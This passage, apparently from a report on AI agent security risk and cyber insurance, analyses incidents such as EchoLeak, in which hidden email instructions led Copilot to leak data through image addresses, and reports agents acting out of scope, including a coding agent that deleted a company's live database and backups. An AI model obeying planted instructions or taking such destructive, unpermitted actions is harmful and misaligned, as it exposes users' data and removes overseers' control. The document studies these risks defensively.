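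EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's mail and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, even if the employee had never opened it, follow the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The browser would then load the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker.

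The attack depended on the agent, because an ordinary search tool would only have displayed the attacker's text. Getting the data out also required a more conventional weakness, which was that the page could load images through an address Microsoft trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak shows that this kind of attack could work against a widely used product, but it does not add to a count of losses. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act does not require flaws like this to be reported unless they cause harm.

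By contrast, the theft through Salesloft's Drift had many victims but did not involve the model. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to other systems, including Salesforce, where many keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift access tokens to copy data directly from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, and that the campaign had potentially affected more than 700 organizations. Salesloft traced the theft to an intrusion into its account on GitHub, a service for storing code.

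The attackers didn't need to trick a model, and a simple chat form with the same tokens would have exposed the same data, so the agent was incidental. Connecting Drift still added risk, because a company that had never connected it would have had no Drift token to steal.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. A flaw in this software, CVE-2025-12420, let an outsider without a password act as any user whose email address they knew. AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, explained that the interface for ServiceNow's chat agent accepted one secret key shared across customers and then identified the user by email address alone. AppOmni showed that an attacker could pose as an administrator and have an AI agent create a new account with full privileges.

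The shared key and the weak identity check are old kinds of mistake. The agent contributed by making them more damaging, because it could carry out many more actions than an older chatbot with fixed menus. In October 2025, ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts. When the flaw became public in January 2026, the company said it knew of no attacks that had used it.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool while trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test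 that contained malware.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer "together with an internal AI tool" to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

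In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal lists the other steps in the attack, including a poisoned software installer, a reused credential and an overly broad permission for deploying software. "None of it required a model," says Segal, who runs a company that sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. The AI tool's role seems to be contributory, but this is provisional because the public accounts don't explain what the tool was, whose permissions it used, or whether the attackers could have reached the two developers another way.

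The attackers may not have tricked a model, and the right fix depends on whether they did. Binance's post-mortem refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", and Greig reports that the attackers could replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. If they replaced the AI tool, it may have been a convenient place to hide malware. If they instead got a working agent to misuse its permissions, the incident would be an example of a confused deputy attack.

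The record also changed as the investigation went on. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, suggested that the cause might be one engineer's compromised laptop, while the post-mortem four days later described the longer chain. A database that recorded only the first statement would not count this as an AI incident. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that Binance is withholding some technical details so that others can't use them to plan attacks, and that it intends to have an independent review.

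| Case | Acting identity | Role of the agent | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The employee using Copilot | Necessary | None, a disclosed flaw |
| Salesloft Drift | Drift's account at each customer | Incidental | Stolen data, no reliable total cost |
| ServiceNow | Any user the attacker chose | Contributory | None, a disclosed flaw |
| Binance | Not public for the AI step | Contributory, provisionally | About $6.3 billion stolen |

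Attributing the Binance loss to the AI tool would require knowing what would have happened without it. The tool added almost nothing if the attackers could have reached the two developers a week later by other means, but the whole theft depended on it if it was their only way in. The published facts fit either case. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because Binance and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by early November.

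In both thefts, attackers used stolen credentials to take the assets. This fits research cited by Pustozerova and colleagues, which found that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to elaborate attacks on a model. Only one of the four cases strictly needed the agent, but these cases are well known because they are unusual, so that proportion may not hold for incidents in general.

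### A catalogue of MCP flaws

Larger collections avoid the problem of picking famous cases, though they have others. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects flaws in software that uses MCP, taken from entries dated January 2025 to February 2026 in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Wang works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the other two work at the payment company Visa.

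The search returned 119 records, but only 24 remained after checking. MCP is also an abbreviation in chip packaging and industrial control, so 72 of the records had nothing to do with AI. The researchers also removed duplicates, withdrawn entries, passing mentions and incomplete reports. Counting the unchecked search results would have overestimated the number of flaws about fivefold.

Of the 24 flaws, 21 had a critical or high severity rating. Two thirds let an attacker run unauthorized commands or code, or reach files outside a permitted folder. In 18 cases, the software did not check its input properly. He and colleagues suggest that the ratings are high because MCP servers often have privileged access to files and databases. Another reason may be that researchers have more incentive to look for serious flaws and publish them.

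These are mostly conventional programming mistakes, and attackers can exploit many of the server flaws without involving a model. One was in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code. Before an update in December 2025, the server passed certain inputs to a command without checking them. An attacker who controlled the connecting program could send a harmful input directly. Another attacker could hide instructions in content the agent reads and get the model to send the input. Both attacks use the same flaw, but by the replacement test, the agent would be necessary only in the second. A catalogue of flaws can't show whether anyone carried out either attack.

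Dates in the catalogue can also mislead readers about trends. Fourteen of the 24 flaws are dated January 2025, but only because many records give just the year and the researchers' software filled in the first of January. A chart by month would therefore show a false spike in discoveries that month.

### Damage without an attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study from the data security vendor Cyera, examines harm that agents cause while trying to do their job. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included incident databases, the security press and online developer discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 relevant cases, including 188 in which an autonomous system directly harmed an organization without an outside attacker.

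The best-known case is PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent that was supposed to work in a test environment hit a credential problem and deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy. Brackwater's agent can also write to every table, so it too could destroy data without an attacker.

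The totals are harder to use. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 instead of 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also mention three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. This could be a coincidence, or several websites may have retold the same story with different details.

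Sorting errors could matter a lot because few of the source records are relevant. If a model wrongly accepted only 1% of the roughly 6,900 irrelevant records, it would add about 69 false cases. The manual review presumably removed many of these, but Cyera gives no error rate. Some examples also have a doubtful connection to agents. The database behind Sears Home Services' AI support service was publicly accessible, so it would have exposed customers' records even without a chatbot.

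Halamish and Tokarev expect that the real number of incidents is much higher, particularly for exposed secrets and excessive permissions, because companies can fix these quietly or never notice them. The missing cases affect the mix of recorded incidents as well as the total. Cyera found 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code and only 22 of exposed data. A deleted database is hard to hide from customers, so the ratio may depend more on which incidents become public than on what agents do.

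### Surveys and annual reports

Surveys can cover incidents that never became public. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security, which sells security for AI agents. Only 29% reported a measurable impact on their organization, while 35.6% had caught a near miss before it caused serious harm. Together these groups make up 64.6%, so near misses probably account for more than half of the 65% in the title.

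Even the 29% is a share of companies, not a rate per agent. A company with many agents is more likely to have seen at least one of them misbehave. Suppose each agent has the same independent chance of acting out of scope during the survey period. A 19% chance per agent would produce the 65% figure if each company had 5 agents, and a 2.1% chance would produce it if each had 50. The same survey result is therefore consistent with per-agent rates that differ ninefold.

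Many of the companies couldn't have supplied better numbers. In the same survey, 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, and 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done over the previous 30 days, so they had no dependable way to find incidents.

Other surveys ask even broader questions. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) summarizes one in which 88% of organizations reported "confirmed or suspected" incidents, so a suspicious log entry could count as much as a stolen database. Without separate figures for confirmed cases, the 88% can't be used to estimate losses.

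The main annual breach reports are more consistent from year to year, but they cover only organizations that have already had a breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 covered 600 such organizations, and 13% of them reported breaches of AI models or applications. That figure is a share of breached organizations, not of all companies using AI. IBM also found that 97% of the organizations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. To judge whether the missing controls made a breach more likely, one would need to know how many companies without such a breach also lacked them.

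Vendors pay for many of these studies, and they benefit when the problem looks large. Two months after publishing its 188 cases, Cyera launched Agent Guardian, a product meant to address the same kind of problem. The cases may still be accurate, and vendors often see incidents that nobody else can. The incentive is more likely to affect choices such as counting near misses or putting the broadest figure in the headline.

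### Why more incidents need not mean more risk

The number of incidents that become public depends on three things:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{agents in use} \times \text{incidents per agent} \times \text{share reported}$$

Only the middle term measures how risky an agent is. The table uses invented figures, and the number of reports doubles in every scenario for the following year.

| | Agents in use | Incidents per 1,000 agents | Share reported | Reported incidents |
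|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| This year | 10,000 | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| Next year, twice as many agents | 20,000 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| Next year, agents twice as risky | 10,000 | 40 | 10% | 40 |
| Next year, twice as much reporting | 10,000 | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| Next year, four times as many agents, half as risky | 40,000 | 10 | 10% | 40 |

If deployments and incidents both double, the rate of incidents per deployment stays the same. In the last row, incidents have doubled even though agents have become much safer.

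In Cyera's data, Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They attribute the timing largely to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. That explanation is plausible, but it means that at least part of the increase comes from more agents being in use. Press coverage probably grew too. Nobody can tell from the case counts whether an individual agent became more or less dangerous.

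Counting agents would help, but the count is too crude for some purposes because one agent may answer ten emails a day and another ten thousand. Attacks through incoming mail would be better measured as successful hijacks per 100,000 emails, or per attempted attack if a company can detect the attempts. Accidental deletions would be better measured per task in which the agent had permission to delete something.

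Selective disclosure is harder to correct. The share of incidents reported varies with the type of harm, the law and the victim's reputation. It can also depend on the situation of the person who made the mistake. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a secret job interview has a personal reason to keep quiet. Correcting for this would require a separate, confidential count to compare with the public one.

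### What Brackwater can take from the records

One confirmed incident is enough to show that an attack path is realistic, so a company can check its attack graph against incident records even without knowing how often attackers use each path. Brackwater's graph had a path through a hijacked agent and another through the engineer's laptop. Based on the Drift theft, Brackwater could add a path that starts at the agent's supplier, where an attacker might steal the access tokens without contacting Brackwater. Based on the PocketOS incident, it could check whether the engineer's account can also delete the backups.

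Brackwater can also record how many injection attempts its agent receives and how many succeed. In a hypothetical year, the agent answers 60,000 emails and the security team finds 50 injection attempts, none of which worked. At 95% confidence, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 5.8%. If 100 companies with similar agents recorded the same results, they would have about 5,000 attempts between them, and the upper limit would fall to about 0.06%. Pooling works only if the companies define an attempt the same way and report the years in which nothing happened.

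### Comparing companies with and without agents

The most useful records for estimating how much exposure agents add would cover both companies that use agents and companies that don't. The comparison must include all security losses, even those with no apparent link to AI. Companies without agents can't have agent incidents, so counting only incidents labeled as AI-related would make agents look harmful even if they prevented more thefts than they caused.

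Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading because they differed before anyone connected an agent. It is better to measure both groups before and after the adopters connect their agents. The invented figures below are yearly counts of security incidents with a financial loss, per 1,000 companies.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies that connected agents | 40 | 60 | +20 |
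| Companies that did not | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Difference | 10 | 18 | +8 |

Looking only at adopters over time would give an estimate of 20 extra incidents due to agents. Comparing the groups only after adoption would give an estimate of 18. Combining the two comparisons, a method called difference-in-differences, gives an estimate of 8, because it accounts for both the earlier gap between the groups and the increase that companies without agents also had.

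The estimate of 8 extra incidents is correct only if incidents at the adopters would have risen by 12 without agents, as they did at the other companies. If attackers improved and raised incidents everywhere by the same percentage, the adopters would have had a 40% rise like the other companies, from 40 incidents to 56. Agents would then account for only 4 extra incidents. Several years of data from before adoption would help show which assumption fits better.

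Other differences between companies could distort the result even with good earlier data. Companies that adopt agents may be growing faster and so attract more attackers. They may also install better monitoring at the same time and find incidents they used to miss. A company that has just had a breach may postpone adopting an agent, and if its losses then return to normal, the group without agents will seem to improve. Researchers could reduce the monitoring problem by counting only losses that are hard to overlook, such as stolen money.

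Companies in the group without agents may also be exposed to them. Employees may use agents their company doesn't know about, which is likely where nobody keeps an inventory. A company can lose data through a supplier's agent too. Both kinds of exposure would make the groups look more alike and hide part of any harm from agents.

Random assignment would remove most of the differences between the groups. A software vendor that plans to switch on an agent for all its customers could do so in random order over a year, then compare the customers who already have it with those still waiting. The vendor would have to record losses the same way for both groups. It could also test whether the agent adds more risk for customers with over-permissioned accounts than for others, which would measure amplification directly.

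Such a study would need to be large because serious incidents are rare. By a standard calculation, it would need about 370 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the yearly probability of theft from 2% to 6%, as in Brackwater's example. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 in each group. Few researchers can follow that many companies, but insurers already know which companies they cover and which of them made a claim.

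## How insurers estimate and price the added loss

Insurers usually start pricing a year of risk by estimating the expected annual loss. Suppose the theft of Brackwater's payment table would cost the company $2 million, another invented figure. Multiplying this by the yearly probability of theft under each setup gives that setup's expected annual loss.

| Setup | Yearly probability of theft | Expected annual loss |
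|---|---:|---:|
| No agent, broad database role | 0.02 | $40,000 |
| Agent, broad database role | 0.06 | $120,000 |
| Agent, narrow database role | 0.02 | $40,000 |

The agent adds $80,000 a year to the expected loss, and narrowing the role saves the same amount. With the narrow role and no agent, the probability would be 0.01 and the expected loss $20,000, so the agent still accounts for $20,000 a year.

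These figures cover only one harm. Even with the narrow role, a hijacked agent could send out the contact details of all 200,000 customers. It might also delete orders by mistake or promise refunds the company doesn't owe. The calculation leaves out the wages the agent saves and the cost of narrowing the role, and it uses the same cost for every theft.

### How FAIR divides up a loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a common way to express security risk in money. According to the FAIR Institute's *Cyber Risk Scenario Taxonomy* (2025), an analysis starts from a scenario that names the attacker and method, the asset, the effect and the period. For Brackwater, the scenario could be a stranger hijacking the support agent by email within the next year and stealing the payment table.

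The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* explains the next step. The analyst estimates how many attempts attackers make, what share of them turn into losses, and how much each loss costs. FAIR calls the share of successful attempts "vulnerability", although elsewhere the word usually means a particular flaw. Brackwater's agent gives

$$\underbrace{50}_{\text{attempts per year}} \times \underbrace{0.001 \times 0.8}_{\text{share that become losses}} \times \underbrace{\$2{,}000{,}000}_{\text{cost per theft}} = \$80{,}000$$

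The 0.001 is the success rate of a hijack attempt, and 0.8 is the chance that the hijacked agent then sends out the table. A more resistant model lowers the 0.001, a restriction on outgoing mail lowers the 0.8, and a faster response may lower the cost.

Insurers' claims reports provide real figures for the same calculation, but for all cyber incidents combined. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that 1.54% of the insurer Coalition's policyholders made a claim in 2025, at an average loss of $116,000. That comes to about $1,800 per policyholder. Brackwater's invented 6% for a single kind of theft is about four times Coalition's rate for all claims, so the example should not be treated as typical.

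The cost per incident depends heavily on the size of the company. Chubb's average claim in 2025 was about $142,000 for small and medium-sized companies and $759,000 for mid-sized ones (Insurance Journal, 2026). A company that uses an average cost from an insurer's report should check whose claims it includes.

### Ranges instead of single figures

The figure of 50 attempts by strangers is an estimate. The Open Group, which maintains the FAIR standards, has analysts enter an estimate as a distribution, meaning a range of values with a probability for each part of the range.

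Suppose Brackwater is 95% confident of each of these ranges for the agent:

- between 10 and 250 attempts a year;
- a hijack success rate between 0.02% and 0.29%, as in its red-team exercise;
- an average cost per theft between $1 million and $4 million.

Multiplying the three low values gives an expected loss of $1,600 a year, and multiplying the three high values gives $2.3 million. This range is too wide because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction at once. A simulation accounts for this by drawing one value at random from each input's distribution, multiplying them, and repeating this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and each is lognormal (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale), 95% of the results fall between about $7,000 and $550,000.

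That is still an 80-fold range, but it reflects the uncertainty better than the single figure of $80,000. The number of attempts has the widest range of the three inputs, so counting injection attempts in the company's own mail would narrow the result more than a better estimate of the cost would. The inputs may not be independent here either, because attackers who find an agent easy to hijack will probably try more often. That would make the true range wider.

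### Why insurers watch the worst years

Brackwater loses an average of $120,000 a year, but it loses nothing in 94 years out of 100 and may lose millions in the other six. The estimates below for the worst years assume at most one theft a year and lognormally distributed theft costs with a median of $1 million and a mean of $2 million.

| | No agent, broad role | Agent, broad role | Agent, narrow role |
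|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average year | $40,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss exceeded one year in 100 | $1.0 million | $3.1 million | $1.0 million |
| Loss exceeded one year in 250 | $2.7 million | $5.9 million | $2.7 million |

The last two rows describe the tail of the distribution, the rare and very large losses. Insurers care about the tail because they have to keep enough capital to pay for it. For example, an insurer might have 1,000 customers who each have an expected loss of $40,000 a year. If each has a 2% chance per year of losing $2 million, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, give or take a few, and $40 million is usually close to enough to pay them. If each instead has a 0.02% chance of losing $200 million, the expected total is still $40 million a year, but about one year in six brings at least one claim, and a single claim equals five years of expected losses.

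Losses from actual claims are uneven too. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of the insurer's own claims, found that extortion made up 5.8% of claims in the first half of 2026 but 73% of losses. The average extortion claim therefore cost about 44 times as much as the average non-extortion claim.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, argues that agents may be making the tail of the loss distribution heavier even as they become more reliable. From 2023 to 2025, its index of public AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, but the worst cases became more severe, going from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. The paper considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions.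 Its incident index also mixes many kinds of harm, so it provides little evidence about hijacked agents in particular.

### What underwriters ask and check

Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a company and at what price, traditionally rely on a questionnaire. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a Philadelphia Indemnity form on which applicants report the percentage of their revenue that comes from AI software or services. This might identify a company that sells AI, but Brackwater sells garden machinery and could truthfully answer zero.

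Questions about what the agent can do are more useful. According to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, the risk modelling company CyberCube sees insurers watching whether agents have only the permissions they need, whether safeguards apply before an agent takes drastic action such as deleting data, and whether the insured company can detect abnormal behaviour. Brackwater would do badly on at least the first two.

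Trout and colleagues recommend a longer list, including whether the agent acts or only suggests actions, who oversees it, and what its logs record. They also mention the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. Brackwater's agent has all three. An underwriter could find this out in a five-minute conversation and would learn more from it than from the revenue question.

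Insurers also run automated scans of applicants' systems from the outside, which take minutes and show what an attacker would see on the internet, such as an unpatched server. A scan could find an MCP server that lets anyone connect, but it would miss the most important fact about Brackwater, that an agent behind an ordinary mailbox uses an engineer's database account. Some cyber insurers learn about internal security settings through partnerships with cloud providers, which already hold much of this information about their customers.

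Most controls that insurers require or reward are older than AI agents. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for companies with strong security, including a second login factor, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and reliable backups. A company can have a control on paper without using it. A security adviser at Resilience says every client understands the need for a second login factor, but few can say what share of their privileged accounts have it. Insurers may also accept certificates from outside auditors as evidence.

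*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The figure warrants caution because Kenneally's company has a commercial interest in it, as a seller of evidence that underwriters use to price AI risk. "AI incidents" is also a broad category. A second login factor can't stop a chatbot from giving bad advice, but that isn't evidence about whether narrower database permissions would have protected Brackwater.

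### Exclusions and policies that cover AI

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage, because they may have to pay for a risk they never priced. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026.

One response is to exclude AI from coverage. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. The definition in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. Brackwater's agent easily fits this definition. According to the law firm Fenwick, the main exclusion applies to general liability policies and removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage,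 and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

Regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that filings were increasing and that actual use of the exclusions would become clear only as policies came up for renewal.

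The exclusions also differ greatly in breadth. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that an exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley applied to 39 of the threats, while one from Verisk directly named only three, though a court could read Verisk's wording much more broadly.

Brackwater would probably claim for a theft through its agent under its cyber policy. Leung and colleagues expect cyber policies to remain the main cover for prompt injection, but the wording could cause a dispute. These policies often cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and the hijacked agent would log in with a valid account that an engineer gave it. Whether a stranger's email makes that access unauthorized depends on the contract and the court. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue,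 Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, and that companies are asking whether an AI system acting on its own fits the definition of an attacker.

Other insurers expressly cover AI. Leung and colleagues list 14 such products, among them:

| Product | What it covers | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | AI that performs worse than promised | Sold since 2018 |
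| Armilla AI Liability | Errors by models and agents | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC AI Liability | Harm caused by agents | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Coalition's AI endorsement | AI-related cyber incidents | Part of its cyber policy |

Trout and co-authors counted a threat as covered if public material, such as a product page, named it or used wording broad enough to include it, so their results are an upper limit on what the contracts would pay for. Trout and several of the co-authors work for AIUC, which sells one of these policies and maintains the audit standard behind it. AIUC therefore benefits from their case for more AI insurance, audits and testing, though researchers from universities and other insurers also contributed to the blueprint.

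Regulators have done less about insurance for AI losses than about insurers' own use of AI. More than 20 US states had adopted a model bulletin on AI by spring 2026, but Leung and colleagues point out that it concerns how insurers use AI to assess customers and handle claims. They suggest a similar bulletin requiring insurers to state whether a policy covers AI losses, excludes them or leaves the question open.

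### Claims data on agents

We found no public claims data on the frequency or cost of losses from AI agents. Leung and colleagues found none for any of the policies that expressly cover AI, and two of the main sellers had offered such cover for less than two years.

The closest thing to a figure for the added loss comes from the cyber insurer Resilience, which recorded no losses from prompt injection, attacks on models or misuse of agents in the first half of 2026. Its customers have average revenues of about $2 billion, so many of them presumably use agents. Resilience would also have a commercial reason to publicize such losses, so its report of none is more credible.

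The strength of the evidence from zero thefts depends on how many of these customers run agents like Brackwater's. If 100 do, and each has a 4% yearly chance of theft through the agent, Resilience should have seen about two thefts in six months, with a 13% chance of seeing none. With 500 such customers, the chance of seeing none would be practically zero, so the 4% would have to be wrong. Thefts can also go unnoticed for months or be recorded as ordinary data breaches. The figures stop in June, before the Binance theft.

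Most of what insurers publish about AI concerns attackers who use it. A measurement of the exposure added by an organization's own agent should hold attackers' use of AI constant. Resilience, a cyber insurer, traces 85.3% of its losses in the first half of 2026 to social engineering, up from 17.7% two years earlier, and thinks AI has made these deceptions more convincing. At-Bay (2026), another cyber insurer, suspects that AI contributed to a rise in financial fraud, in a guide that also promotes its own email security alerts. Its index of fraud frequency rose from 100 in 2021 to 158 in 2025, but it had already reached 140 in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so most of the rise needs another explanation.

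### When many policyholders lose at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because then a small and predictable share of customers has losses each year. Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause leads to losses at many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of the business market, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services on which agents run. A flaw in a popular connector could also cause losses at many policyholders at once. They cite a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer data, though security researchers found it first.

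Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like Brackwater, each with a 6% yearly chance of a $2 million theft. If the thefts are independent, the insurer expects about 60 a year, and more than 80 would be very unusual. Now suppose the chance is 5% in most years, but one year in 50 a flaw in a shared model raises it to 55%. Each company's average is still 6%, since 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 0.06. But in the bad year the insurer faces about 550 thefts and has to pay $1.1 billion, more than nine times the $120 million it expects to pay on average.

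Incidents at suppliers caused 81.5% of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3% in the first half of 2026. The 2024 period included attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK Global, whose software many other companies depend on. These attacks did not involve AI, but they show how much shared suppliers can matter. An insurer that estimated supplier risk from the 2026 figures alone would greatly underestimate its losses in another year like 2024.

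The danger is lower because model providers offer several models that fail in different ways, and many developers keep a second provider ready. Software that changes every few months also gives a shared flaw less time to do damage. But switching providers helps more with an outage than with a theft, because the data may be stolen before anyone notices the flaw.

For now, insurers mostly control accumulation by keeping limits low and excluding failures at the model provider. Such an exclusion could be hard to apply at Brackwater, because a hijack would involve both a model that followed a stranger's instructions and a company that gave it access to every table. Without detailed logs, the insurer and Brackwater could argue for years about which caused the loss. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses of many policyholders. They consider this the only really new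 problem that AI poses for insurability.

### Premiums as a measure of exposure

An organization could use the increase in its insurance premium to estimate the added exposure. An insurer that sets its prices too low loses money, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than a consultant who is paid either way. It also sees claims from many companies. Insurers can sometimes set useful prices without long records. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers priced accidents remarkably accurately in the 1970s with very little data, helped by engineers who inspected the plants.

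For agents, red-team results could partly replace the missing records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating insured losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and the customer's exposure. Trout and colleagues build test results into a pricing formula:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{expected loss} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

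The expected loss also depends on how much the company uses the agent. Insurers raise or lower the price based on the system's design, the industry and the risk of simultaneous losses.

The formula also shows why a premium is a poor measure of one company's exposure. Suppose the profit margin is 20%, the system and sector factors are 1, and the insurer adds 40% for accumulation only if the company uses an agent. Brackwater's premium would be $50,000 without the agent and $210,000 with it. The $160,000 increase is twice the added expected loss of $80,000. Most of the other $80,000 covers the risk that many other companies suffer losses in the same year, which doesn't make a theft at Brackwater more likely.

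Real premiums may be even less informative, because insurers commonly use revenue or company size to estimate exposure. Connecting an agent changes neither, so Brackwater's premium might stay the same. It could fall if the insurer excluded AI-related losses, but the company would then bear more of the risk. Premiums also vary with competition between insurers, and they reflect only losses above the deductible and below the limit.

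Insurers don't seem to follow the evidence closely when choosing what to cover, either. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that matched their 55 threats to 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products or endorsements covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

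A company can still learn something from prices by asking the same insurer for several quotes at once. Brackwater could request one without the agent, one with it, and one with the agent and the narrow database role, all with the same limit, deductible and wording. A large discount for the narrow role would suggest that the insurer also considers the old permissions a serious part of the problem. If all three quotes were the same, the most likely explanation would be that the insurer had not priced the agent.

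## How auditors check the added exposure

An insurer's quote, like most other measures of an agent's risk, depends on what the company reports about its own systems. Brackwater might report that its agent reads three database tables because the engineer's design document lists three. An auditor who checked the database would find that it reads 40. An audit should provide evidence that the company's list of agents is complete, that each agent has the permissions the company thinks it has, and that the controls worked in practice over a period of time.

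Auditors check the design of a control separately from its operation. Suppose Brackwater's policy requires a manager to approve any reply that promises a refund above $500. The auditor reads the policy and the agent's settings to see whether the control could work. To find out whether it did work, the auditor has to pick large refunds from the past six months and look for the approval behind each one.

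### Finding the agents and their accounts

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any unlisted agent or key. An auditor should compare the registry with records that its owner doesn't control, such as bills from model providers, service accounts, lists of MCP servers and outgoing network traffic.

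Auditors can also use two independent lists to estimate roughly how many agents are on neither. Suppose a company's registry has 60 agents and its bills show 50, with 40 on both lists. The company knows of 70 agents. The registry includes 40 of the 50 agents on the bills, or 80%, so if it includes 80% of all agents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 and about five are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The true number missing is probably higher, because an agent that an employee pays for privately tends to be on neither list.

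Large companies will need to automate this step. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years.

Next, the auditor traces each agent's acting identity by triggering an action and checking which account performed it. At Brackwater, the auditor could email a question about an order and find the resulting query in the database log. The log would show the engineer's account, even if the design document names a different one. The auditor should repeat the test for every tool, because an agent may send mail under one account and query data under another. The auditor should also check whether other programs use the agent's key. If they do, an attacker could steal it from any of them and act as the agent without sending it a message.

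### Permissions granted and permissions used

Once the auditor knows the account, a simple measure shows how much of its access the agent leaves idle:

$$\text{unused share} = 1 - \frac{\text{permissions used}}{\text{permissions granted}}$$

Auditors can measure the share of an agent's permissions that go unused. In an invented example, Brackwater's agent can read 40 tables and read 6 of them in 90 days. If read access to one table counts as one permission, 1 − 6/40 = 85% went unused. The account can also write to every table. If the agent never did, counting those permissions too gives 80 granted, 6 used and 92.5% unused. Because the figure depends on what counts as one permission, the measure is best for following one agent over time.

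Even this simple count is difficult when the agent and the engineer share an account. If together they read 25 tables, the account's unused share is only 37.5%. The auditor has to separate the agent's queries from the engineer's, for instance by checking which computer each query came from.

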